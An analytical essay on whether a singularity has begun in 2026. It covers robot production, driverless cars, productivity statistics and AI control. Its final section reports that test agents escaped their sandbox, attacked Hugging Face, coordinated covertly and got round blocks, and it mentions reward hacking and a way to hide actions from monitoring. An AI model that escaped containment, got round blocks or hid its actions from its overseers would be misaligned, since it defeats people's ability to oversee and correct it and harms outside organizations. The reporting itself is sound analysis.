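A pilot at BMW's factory in South Carolina is an example of the useful work humanoid robots have done so far. Over ten months in 2025, Figure's previous robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours of operation, or about one part every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage. The robot ran for fewer hours than a full-time employee would work in ten months.

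Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number in use at 5 million in 2025, up 9%. Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026) cites the federation's count of 603,000 new installations in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Installations fell by 14% in Europe and 19% in Japan in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a wave that nobody can avoid.

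The table compares these growth rates with that of METR's time horizon for software tasks.

| Measure | Latest figure | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | About a working week | Tenfold | 3.6 months |
| Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | 22,000 to 25,000 | Four- to fivefold | 5 to 6 months |
| Humanoids shipped, pace during 2026 | 16,000 a quarter | 2.7-fold | 8 months |
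| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 603,000 | 11% | 6.6 years |
| Industrial robots in use, 2025 | 5 million | 9% | 8 years |

The second row compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. The third comes from Counterpoint's counts, which rose from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter. It suggests that growth is slowing, though a single quarter could be misleading. Annual totals suggest the same. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) credits Chinese companies with 14,400 humanoids in 2025, about 80% of the world total, which implies a total of around 18,000. If the last quarter of 2026 resembles the third, the 2026 total will be about 55,000, three times the 2025 total.

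Humanoid shipments started from a tiny base and are growing far faster than industrial robot installations, but clearly more slowly than AI's time horizon. Their doubling time shows no sign of shrinking. Even this comparison overstates robots' progress, because shipping twice as many doesn't make any of them more capable.

### Driverless taxis

Self-driving cars are robots that already work among the public. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo's own data show 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Citing regulatory data, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides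 a week in California in September, a record, and that nearly half of its miles there carry no passenger.

Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, its total would double in 16 months, but the next doubling would take almost three years. That would be linear growth, which is slower in the long run than any exponential growth. By contrast, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026), Tesla reports that its robotaxis' total driverless miles grew eightfold in the third quarter, to nearly two million. That is less than 1% of what Waymo had driven by June.

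In November 2026, Waymo stopped motorway trips in every city where it offered them. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) explains that California had banned its driverless cars from the state's motorways after three of them entered a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo kept serving city streets and testing on motorways with specialists at the wheel. A car that is safer on average can still fail in uncommon situations, and a regulator can take it off the road while the company fixes the problem.

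### Optimus

Musk's timetable for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, was a few hundred units in 2025, complex factory tasks by the end of 2026, and sale to the public by the end of 2027. In October 2026, Tesla announced that it had begun producing Optimus in Fremont, California, and said these were the first Optimus robots it had built to production quality. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the company did not give a number of units or a price. The first robots will go to an "Optimus Academy" to collect training data before Tesla assigns them any productive work.

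Tesla's humanoid robots therefore look unlikely to do complex factory tasks by the end of 2026. iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* says that Tesla had not yet shown the latest version in public, and that Musk thought the robot needed more work before it could handle open-ended tasks. He promised a video in the coming months.

Musk has partly kept to his date for sales. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reports that he expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, but told investors not to expect large sales that year. Deliveries to a few businesses would fall well short of sales to the public. Musk also wants to build 20,000 robots a week, which he said would take at least another year. That is just over a million a year, or about 19 times the likely world output of humanoids in 2026. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and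 Musk acknowledges that the slowest part to arrive will limit how fast it can be built.

### Data and touch

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks robots will lag behind chatbots because so little data exists on how to move. Companies could train language models on text already on the internet. In 2025 Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read it all, but nobody has a comparable record of robot movements.

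Companies are now paying for the data instead. In *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, Koetsier (2026) describes Figure's plan to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. If an hour of film costs $20, that would buy 50 million hours, or about 5,700 years. Robots could also collect their own data. According to 易, Tesla plans to put 10,000 to 20,000 robots in its academy. If 20,000 robots practised day and night, they would gain 100,000 years of experience in five years. A million robots would take five weeks.

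This makes Goldberg's gap look temporary, but nobody will buy a million robots just for their data. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough at one job to sell, so that they collect data while they work. Waymo's cars and Galbot's pharmacy robots can already do this.

A robot also learns less from a year of video than from a year of practice. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, argued in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that video leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which people constantly use to adjust their grip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match, even though they could see normally.

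Manufacturers have started to give robots a sense of touch. Figure's newest robot has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that an AgiBot spin-off has made more than 15,000 robot hands, and that the top model can sense touch across its whole surface. But old videos contain no record of pressure, so robots with such hands, or people wearing suitable gloves, would still have to collect that data.

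Figure's results suggest that Brooks's objection applies more to some chores than others. Recordings of people helped a robot a great deal with beds and towels, which are soft and don't need precise handling. A chore like threading a needle would test his argument better, because a slight error in force or position ruins the attempt. Tesla's executives seem to share part of his concern. They told investors that the hands remained the most difficult piece of hardware, partly because the gears have to last.

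### Reliability and safety

With a 56% success rate, Figure's robot fails nearly half the time. If better AI halved the failure rate every year, it would take between five and six years to fall below 1%. Even at 1%, a household that gave the robot ten chores a day would see one fail about every ten days. According to Newsroom America's summary of an October *MIT Technology Review* article, researchers name reliability and data as hurdles to general-purpose humanoids.

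Companies can sell robots that aren't fully reliable yet, though. 1X, another robot maker, is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise it through tasks it can't yet manage. Remote supervision gets robots into homes sooner and could provide training data, but it also lets a stranger see inside the house, and the expert's work reduces the labour each robot saves.

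Safety may improve more slowly, because weight is part of the problem. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid. Better software could prevent many falls, and engineers could make lighter robots or give them wheels.

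Proving that a machine is safe takes time, even if it is perfectly safe. American roads have somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them roughly 250 million miles without a death. Waymo took years to drive that far. More intelligent software can't shorten the distance, though a larger fleet would cover it sooner. Simulation might reduce the real testing needed, if regulators trusted the simulator.

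### Robots that build robots

The most ambitious way to speed up robot production is to have robots build robots. Musk conceded in December 2025 that this wasn't happening yet. Rzeczpospolita has since carried a report that UBTECH has opened a factory where humanoids assemble other humanoids. But industrial robots have long helped to build industrial robots, and their number still takes eight years to double. How much robots can speed up production depends on how much of the work they can do, from making the parts to final assembly.

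Suppose that making one humanoid, including its parts and materials, takes 2,000 hours of human labour, and that a finished robot works 5,000 hours a year at half a person's pace. Each robot then does the equivalent of 2,500 human hours a year, enough to make 1.25 more robots. If robots did all the work, their number would double about every seven months. That is fast, but the exponential growth rate is steady. Doublings would get shorter only if each generation worked faster or took less labour to build. Better AI could help with both, which is why it matters so much whether AI research speeds up.

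If robots could do only 80% of the work, people would have to put in 400 hours for each robot. Building a billion robots a year would then take 400 billion hours of human work, or 200 million people working full-time. As with AI research, the work that machines can't do limits output. New factories, mines and power stations would also take time to build, even with plenty of robots to work on them.

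### Fourteen doublings

Musk forecasts a billion humanoid robots a year, about 18,000 times the 55,000 likely to be made in 2026. Annual output would have to double slightly more than 14 times to reach that number. The table shows how long that would take at different growth rates.

| Growth in yearly output | Years needed | Reaches a billion a year in |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months, like METR's time horizon | 4 | 2030 |
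| Fourfold a year, as in the first half of 2026 | 7 | 2033 |
| 2.7-fold a year, the pace during 2026 | 10 | 2036 |
| Doubling every year | 14 | 2040 |
| 9% a year, the forecast for industrial robots in 2026 | 114 | 2140 |

The early doublings are the easiest. Four would bring output to about 900,000 robots a year, which one factory of the size Tesla plans in Fremont could supply. Making a billion a year would take a thousand such factories and, if each robot had as many parts as Optimus, ten trillion parts a year. Carmakers worldwide build roughly 90 million vehicles a year, after more than a century of growth. If humanoid output doubled every year, it would pass that figure in 2037 and still need more than three doublings to reach a billion. By then, demand might be the main constraint.

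## Does the economy show an acceleration?

If AI and robots are changing the world as fast as Musk says, the effect should eventually appear in output and productivity statistics. These statistics count whatever people pay for, including work that AI benchmarks leave out because a computer can't score it. But they arrive late, and statisticians often revise them.

### Ten times larger in ten years

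In March 2026, Musk predicted that the economy would be more than 10 times its current size in 10 years, according to the transcript from Moonshots with Peter Diamandis. He called this "a fairly comfortable prediction", barring something like a third world war. He didn't say whether he meant the American economy or the world's, but either would have to grow by about 26% a year.

| Growth a year | Size after 10 years | Years to grow tenfold |
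|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (US business output, year to September 2026) | 1.26 times | 101 |
| 3% (roughly the world economy in recent years) | 1.34 times | 78 |
| 10% (roughly China in its fastest decades) | 2.6 times | 24 |
| 26% (Musk's forecast) | 10 times | 10 |

If the American economy kept growing at 2.3% a year for the first five years, it would have to grow by 55% a year for the next five to meet the forecast. Musk seems to be counting on AI that improves itself. In the same interview, he said this process might be fully automated by the end of 2026 and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest.

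Musk expects desk jobs to go first. In the January interview, which The Singju Post transcribed, he said AI could already do half or more of white-collar jobs, but "there's a lot of inertia", which he expected competition to overcome. He noted that "computer" was once a job title, and that a laptop with a spreadsheet now outperforms a skyscraper full of people doing calculations. He said companies run entirely by AI would likewise "demolish" the rest. When Diamandis asked when all white-collar work would be gone, Musk didn't give a date. In March he said that Tesla planned no layoffs and would employ more people, each producing far more.

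Musk's answer to the loss of jobs is "universal high income", which would let everyone have whatever they want. Fortune (2026) notes that he proposed it in 2024 without explaining how it would work. In January he admitted he still hadn't figured it all out, but his best guess was that prices would fall because output would grow faster than the money supply. By March he was also talking about the government issuing money to people.

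Musk's basic reasoning is sound, though economists would add that prices also depend on how often people spend each dollar. If output rose tenfold while total spending stayed the same, prices would fall by 90%. Lower prices don't help someone who has lost all their income, so his plan also needs the payments. Prices are still rising. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence*, put American inflation in late 2026 at between 3.5% and 4%.

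### Six tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed a way to detect the kind of acceleration Musk predicts. He defined an economic singularity as a boundary that computing and AI might cross, after which economic growth would speed up sharply. In a 2015 working-paper version, he wrote that the key question was how easily information technology could replace other inputs, such as human labour.

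The outcome again depends on whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below 1. Below 1, computers account for a smaller share of costs as they get cheaper, much as lighting did, and the economy remains limited by everything else. Above 1, companies respond to lower prices by using so many more computers that computers' share of costs rises. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the elasticity is 1.25, the amount of labour never changes, and technology makes capital (machines, buildings and software) 10% more effective every year. In that simulation, growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays the same.

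A simplified calculation shows why. Output grows at capital's share of income, s, multiplied by the growth of effective capital. Effective capital grows by 10% a year from better technology, plus whatever investment adds. If investment makes the capital stock grow as fast as output, at a rate g, then g = s × (10% + g), which gives

g = 10% × s ÷ (1 − s)

If capital improves by 10% a year, output grows by 2.5% a year when capital receives 20% of income, by 10% when it receives 50%, and by 40% when it receives 80%. Musk's 26% annual growth would require capital to receive about 72% of income. Real economies grow more slowly than this formula implies because most capital improves by much less than 10% a year, but the formula explains why Nordhaus looked for a rising capital share.

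According to Overcoming Bias, the best estimates in the 2015 version counted against an approaching singularity on four of his six tests. He concluded in both versions that the singularity was not near. The table applies the tests to figures available in late 2026.

| Nordhaus's test | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | No reliable up-to-date estimate |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it has fallen since 2024 |
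| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, workers' share is at a record low |
| Capital is growing relative to output | Hard to interpret |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Yes, though equipment is only back to its share of the early 2000s |
| More productivity growth is missing from official accounts | No regular measurements |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators that its researchers update monthly, uses only the second, third and fifth of these. It leaves out the fourth because the ratio of capital to output could rise or fall. Companies might first build a lot of machines that don't yet produce much, which would raise the ratio. But in a fully automated economy each machine would produce more and more, and the ratio would fall.

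### Productivity

American productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Nearly all of that came from higher output, as hours worked barely changed. But an annual rate extends three months of growth over a whole year, and quarterly figures fluctuate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the increase over a full year, which is more informative.

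US productivity grew 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*. Growth slowed over the two years in which METR's time horizon rose from less than an hour to about a working week. The slowdown is small enough that later revisions could change it. In November, for example, the government raised its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%.

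Productivity growth looks better over a longer period. It has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. AI may have contributed, but this period began almost three years before ChatGPT came out, and the pandemic disrupted the early figures. The faster growth is also only a return to normal, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 2.1% a year.

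A change on the scale Musk describes would easily show up in the statistics. Suppose desk workers account for 40% of all hours worked. If companies had replaced half of them with AI and still produced as much, output per hour would have risen by 25%. Whatever AI can do, companies haven't yet used it to replace anywhere near half of their desk workers.

### Who gets the income

The third test gives Musk his best evidence. Workers received 53.0% of business output as pay and benefits in the third quarter, which The Tribune reports is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times, uses a broader measure and puts workers' share of all domestic income at 49.6%. If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year since 1929 in which workers received less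 than half. Corporate profits made up a record 13.2%, up from 9% in the year before the pandemic.

But the decline began long before modern AI. On the broader measure, workers' share peaked at about 58% in 1970. Economists attribute the decline to older technology, globalization, weaker unions and the rise of a few very profitable companies. The fall from 58% to 49.6% took 56 years, an average of 0.15 percentage points a year. At that pace, capital's share would take more than 140 years to reach the 72% in the simplified calculation. The recent decline has been faster, and AI may be partly responsible, but high profits at companies such as Nvidia could fall as competitors enter the market.

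The Stanford Digital Economy Lab counts the capital share as "strong evidence" of a transformation. Its researchers fit a trend to the years before 2020, simulate how each indicator would have moved if it had stayed around its 2010 level, and compare the simulations with the actual figures. They count an actual figure as strong evidence if it is higher than 95% of the simulations, and as mild evidence if it is higher than 80% to 95% of them. Because the simulations stay around the 2010 level, a trend that began before AI and continued at the same pace can count as strong evidence. The researchers themselves say the capital share "continues its historical upward trend".

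In July 2026, the researchers rated two of their 12 indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. If nothing had changed since 2010, and the indicators moved independently, the researchers would expect two or three to rate as mild or strong by chance. Six did, but several indicators measure similar things, such as different kinds of software spending. Output and productivity growth, which an economic singularity would have to raise, were both neutral. The researchers concluded there was "no decisive evidence of transformation".

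### AI companies and their customers

AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than anything in the national statistics. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was nearing $70 billion. Reuters, also citing an unnamed source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Together that would be about $135 billion a year, less than half a percent of the size of the American economy, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

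This growth must soon either slow down or change the whole economy. If the $135 billion tripled every year, it would reach about $11 trillion in 2030, more than a third of current annual US output. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what AI contributes. It includes what companies spend on AI even if they gain nothing from it, and leaves out the value of good medical advice from a free chatbot.

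American firms have taken up AI more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census Bureau surveys in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that growth rate, the share would double in a little over two years, while METR's time horizon doubles in less than four months. The survey also counts a firm that uses AI to write the occasional email the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

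Big companies are further ahead in using AI, but they have gained little extra profit from it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their profits before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Profits can understate the benefit, because if every company in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. Even then, output should rise or prices should fall.

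Software companies should be among the first to benefit, because AI has become so good at programming. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not increase to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for it, and users have limited time for new software. Anthropic has hit a similar bottleneck in code review.

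### Jobs

The American job market was weak in late 2026, but it didn't appear to have been severely disrupted. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Unemployment was only 4%, though it fell partly because people left the labour force. Layoffs had been steady in September at about 1.6 million, and there were 7.5 million job openings. Anna Wong of Bloomberg Economics suspected that AI was holding down pay, which had risen by only 3% in a year. She pointed to different rates of pay growth in goods and services industries, but many other things affect the two differently, including the tariffs and energy costs of 2026.

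The clearest sign of an effect is in the employment of young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tracked millions of workers through the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or rose. The team's August 2026 update put employment of these young workers 19% below that of their peers.

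Some economists suspect that remote work, rather than AI, has reduced hiring of beginners in the jobs most exposed to AI. These are mostly desk jobs, and many of them moved out of the office during the pandemic. Beginners learn a lot from sitting next to experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff work from home has less reason to hire them. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology also hit some of the same occupations at about the same time.

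The Stanford team tested the remote-work explanation in 2025 by leaving out occupations that people can do from home, and still found a gap. They also compared workers within the same company to account for problems that affect all of a company's staff. Remote work could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. A change in what companies expect from graduates could also explain part of it.

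Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the effect on total employment would be small. If young workers in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall amounts to about 0.4% of all jobs, and some of those affected will have found other work. The title of the 2026 update begins "No Widespread Displacement". The shortfall matters more as a warning, because companies find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff, and a company that trains no beginners will eventually run short of experts.

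Marcus points out that some companies have rehired people after replacing them with AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, then started hiring people again in 2025 because service quality had suffered. The same year, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs because of a new voice bot and reversed the decision when calls increased. These cases show that managers can overestimate AI, but the models involved were much weaker than those of late 2026, so a company that tried again now might not have to rehire people.

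### Is adoption just slow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that putting a technology to use takes much longer than inventing it. Companies have to find products that work, train their staff, change how they organize work and satisfy regulators, and better models do little to speed up most of that. Musk's "inertia" is the same idea, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to last for decades.

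Their main example is electricity. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories. Many owners who switched replaced the steam engine with one large motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let factories spread out on one floor and arrange machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings and new habits among managers. Factory productivity finally surged in the 1920s, growing about 5% a year.

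AI should spread faster than electricity did, because most offices already have the computers they need and a company can try AI for a few dollars without putting up a building. But even at its peak, the surge from electricity was less than a fifth of the 26% a year that Musk's forecast requires, and it was confined to factories.

If slow adoption is the main problem, AI's abilities are already worth far more than the statistics show. National productivity growth might stay near 2% for several more years and then rise as companies reorganize. The first to reorganize would pull well ahead of their competitors. The profits that McKinsey hasn't yet found would begin to appear among the companies that have used agents the longest.

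### Or do weak links limit growth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has an explanation that offers less hope of a boom. He argues that most production is like a chain, only as strong as its weakest link. A new medicine needs chemistry, clinical trials, approval, factories and doctors, so even if AI did the chemistry instantly, patients would still have to wait for the trials.

The formula for AI research also applies to the economy, where the tasks that machines can't do limit total output. Suppose AI did all desk work for free, that desk work is 40% of all work, and that the displaced workers moved to the remaining jobs. If the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, output could rise at most 1.7-fold. If tasks can partly replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the limit is 2.8-fold. For output to rise tenfold, machines would have to do 90% of all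 work in the first case and 68% in the second. Musk's forecast therefore depends on robots, whose output is growing more slowly than AI's abilities.

A 2.8-fold increase over ten years would still be growth of almost 11% a year, faster than China's in its best decades. But Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti expect machines to take over the remaining tasks slowly. In their model, which they fitted to past automation in the United States, growth accelerates, but output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher in 2060. The 2040 figure amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the statistics. The model's main weakness is that it is fitted to a period when no machine could do research or write software.

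Musk's spreadsheet example supports Jones's argument more than Musk seems to realize. Musk said that a company with even a few cells filled in by hand couldn't compete with a fully automated one. If that is true, automating most of a company's work brings only modest gains, and the large gains come when the last human task is automated. Musk argues that competition will eliminate that task too, but it can't while the law requires a human signature or no machine can do the job.

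The falling share of income going to workers is slight evidence against weak links. When tasks are hard to substitute, spending shifts towards the ones that remain expensive, which are the ones people still do, so workers' share should rise. It can still fall if machines keep taking over new tasks quickly enough, or for reasons unrelated to automation.

The evidence so far fits either slow adoption or weak links, and both can be true. Companies may have more code but few extra releases because they haven't learned to use AI, or because coding was never what limited releases. The two explanations imply different outcomes over the next few years, and neither matches Musk's forecast.

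| By about 2030 | Musk | Slow adoption | Weak links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in US productivity | More than 20% a year | Near 2%, then rising, perhaps towards 5% | Between 2% and 3% |
| Companies rebuilt around AI | Drive the others out of business | Pull well ahead of the others | Gain at first, then wait for the same human tasks |
| Pay for work that AI can't do | Matters less as prices fall | Changes little until adoption spreads | Rises faster than other pay |

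The companies that adopted AI earliest will provide the first useful evidence, years before the national figures do. If software firms that have used agents since 2025 are releasing several times as many successful products by 2028, the rest of the economy can probably grow a lot by catching up. If they are still producing far more code but only 30% more releases, wider adoption alone is unlikely to bring a boom.

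## Is AI beyond prediction or control?

Even if the economy is growing at its usual pace, the singularity could have begun in the sense that AI has become impossible to predict or stop. These are separate claims, since engineers can switch off a machine even when they can't predict its next move, and eclipses are predictable but unstoppable.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that attracted worldwide attention in January 2026. It developed around software by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, now called OpenClaw, which lets an agent read its owner's files, browse the web and send messages. The agents posted technical tips and complaints about their owners, and one called for private spaces where people could not read their conversations. Ma (2026) reports in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that Moltbook prompted Musk's remark about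 "the very early stages of the singularity".

People seem to have had a large part in the most alarming posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting alone, which check the site on a regular schedule, from agents prompted by people, which post at irregular intervals. A restart of the platform offered a second check, because autonomous agents couldn't return until their owners noticed the outage and logged them in again. The claims of consciousness, the new religions and the anti-human manifestos came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of human prompting. Of six viral phenomena, four showed such signs, the platform's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

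Timing is only indirect evidence, and much of the site was clearly automated. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that the busiest account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes. But nobody has verified that every account was a machine. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and some posters may be people imitating agents.

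The agents that did act alone showed little sign of plotting together. When one commented on another's post, the second almost never reciprocated, and two-way exchanges were 23 times rarer than on human social networks. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a more modest worry than Musk's. He called the site "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale" and thought the wider effects of such networks would be hard to anticipate.

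### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, agents cooperated on a large scale without permission. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The agents got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Shivam reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over several days, and that the agents changed tactics whenever they were blocked. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which the test should have kept apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said the models were after the test's answer key, but METR concluded they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

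The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company realized only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them and was able to stop them.

James Barrat took the break-in as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, of Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping the test environment would be one part of a singularity, but that AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, which "didn't happen at all". The agents were pursuing the score that people had told them to pursue throughout, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called the break-in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

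Jackson and Ó hÉigeartaigh are probably right about the goals, but people can lose control of something that has no goals, as a driver does when a car's accelerator sticks. An agent with a goal it got from someone else might also resist a shutdown, because it can't finish its task once it is off. Jackson's point about self-sustenance matters more. A company can shut down a model that runs only on computers the company controls, but not one that has copied its weights elsewhere and found a way to keep running.

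Jon Crowcroft, the Cambridge professor who blamed the attack on incompetence, told Live Science that isolating risky software is routine. He helped build a system that keeps confidential health data behind double firewalls, and Britain's financial regulator has a safe environment for testing trading algorithms. Gary Marcus, who says we could switch AI off if we wanted to, thinks ordinary guardrails would have prevented the break-in. If they are right, the break-in calls for better engineering and is not a sign of the singularity.

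Events since then partly support this view, but also suggest the engineering is harder than Crowcroft implies. Anthropic disclosed in late July that Claude had hacked several outside organizations during security tests. In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, also found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations hadn't verified the fixes.

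When OpenAI had teams of agents attack its improved defences, the agents found previously unknown flaws. As models get better at finding such flaws, a test environment that was secure last year may not be secure now. The same ability helped OpenAI, which fixed the flaws before resuming training. Barrat's conclusion therefore goes beyond his evidence. OpenAI lost control of some agents for a while and then regained it, though nothing guarantees that a company will always notice a loss of control in time.

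### What the pauses show

If AI were already unstoppable, companies wouldn't be able to pause it, yet OpenAI and Anthropic did so several times in 2026.

| Company and month | What it held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Paused for two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training exercises and outside hacking tests | Training exercises paused for several weeks |
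| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October, within 11 days of the incident |
| OpenAI, October | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out by late November |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | Postponed to January at the earliest |

All of these were partial. Anthropic's latest delay will last at least six weeks, and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that no security incident prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, but that its smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time.

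Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay, since only Anthropic knew when training was due to start. The blog's author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because its October share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic also kept selling new models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

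The pauses show that companies can stop some of this work, but not that a company could stay paused for long and remain competitive. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

### Could the whole industry stop?

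In the July statement "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 researchers asked for the means to slow AI development, but not for an immediate slowdown. Their request implies that they don't think adequate means exist.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Part of his reason was the Hugging Face attack. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally out of line with human intentions, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador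 que renunció* (2026) points out that admitting evaluators does not itself slow AI down, and that every part of the plan that would do so depends on parties other than Anthropic.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. But by the time Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reproduced an Axios column on the subject in December, eleven weeks had passed with no new laws and no real enforcement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says that Google, whose AI chief had backed the idea, released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November.

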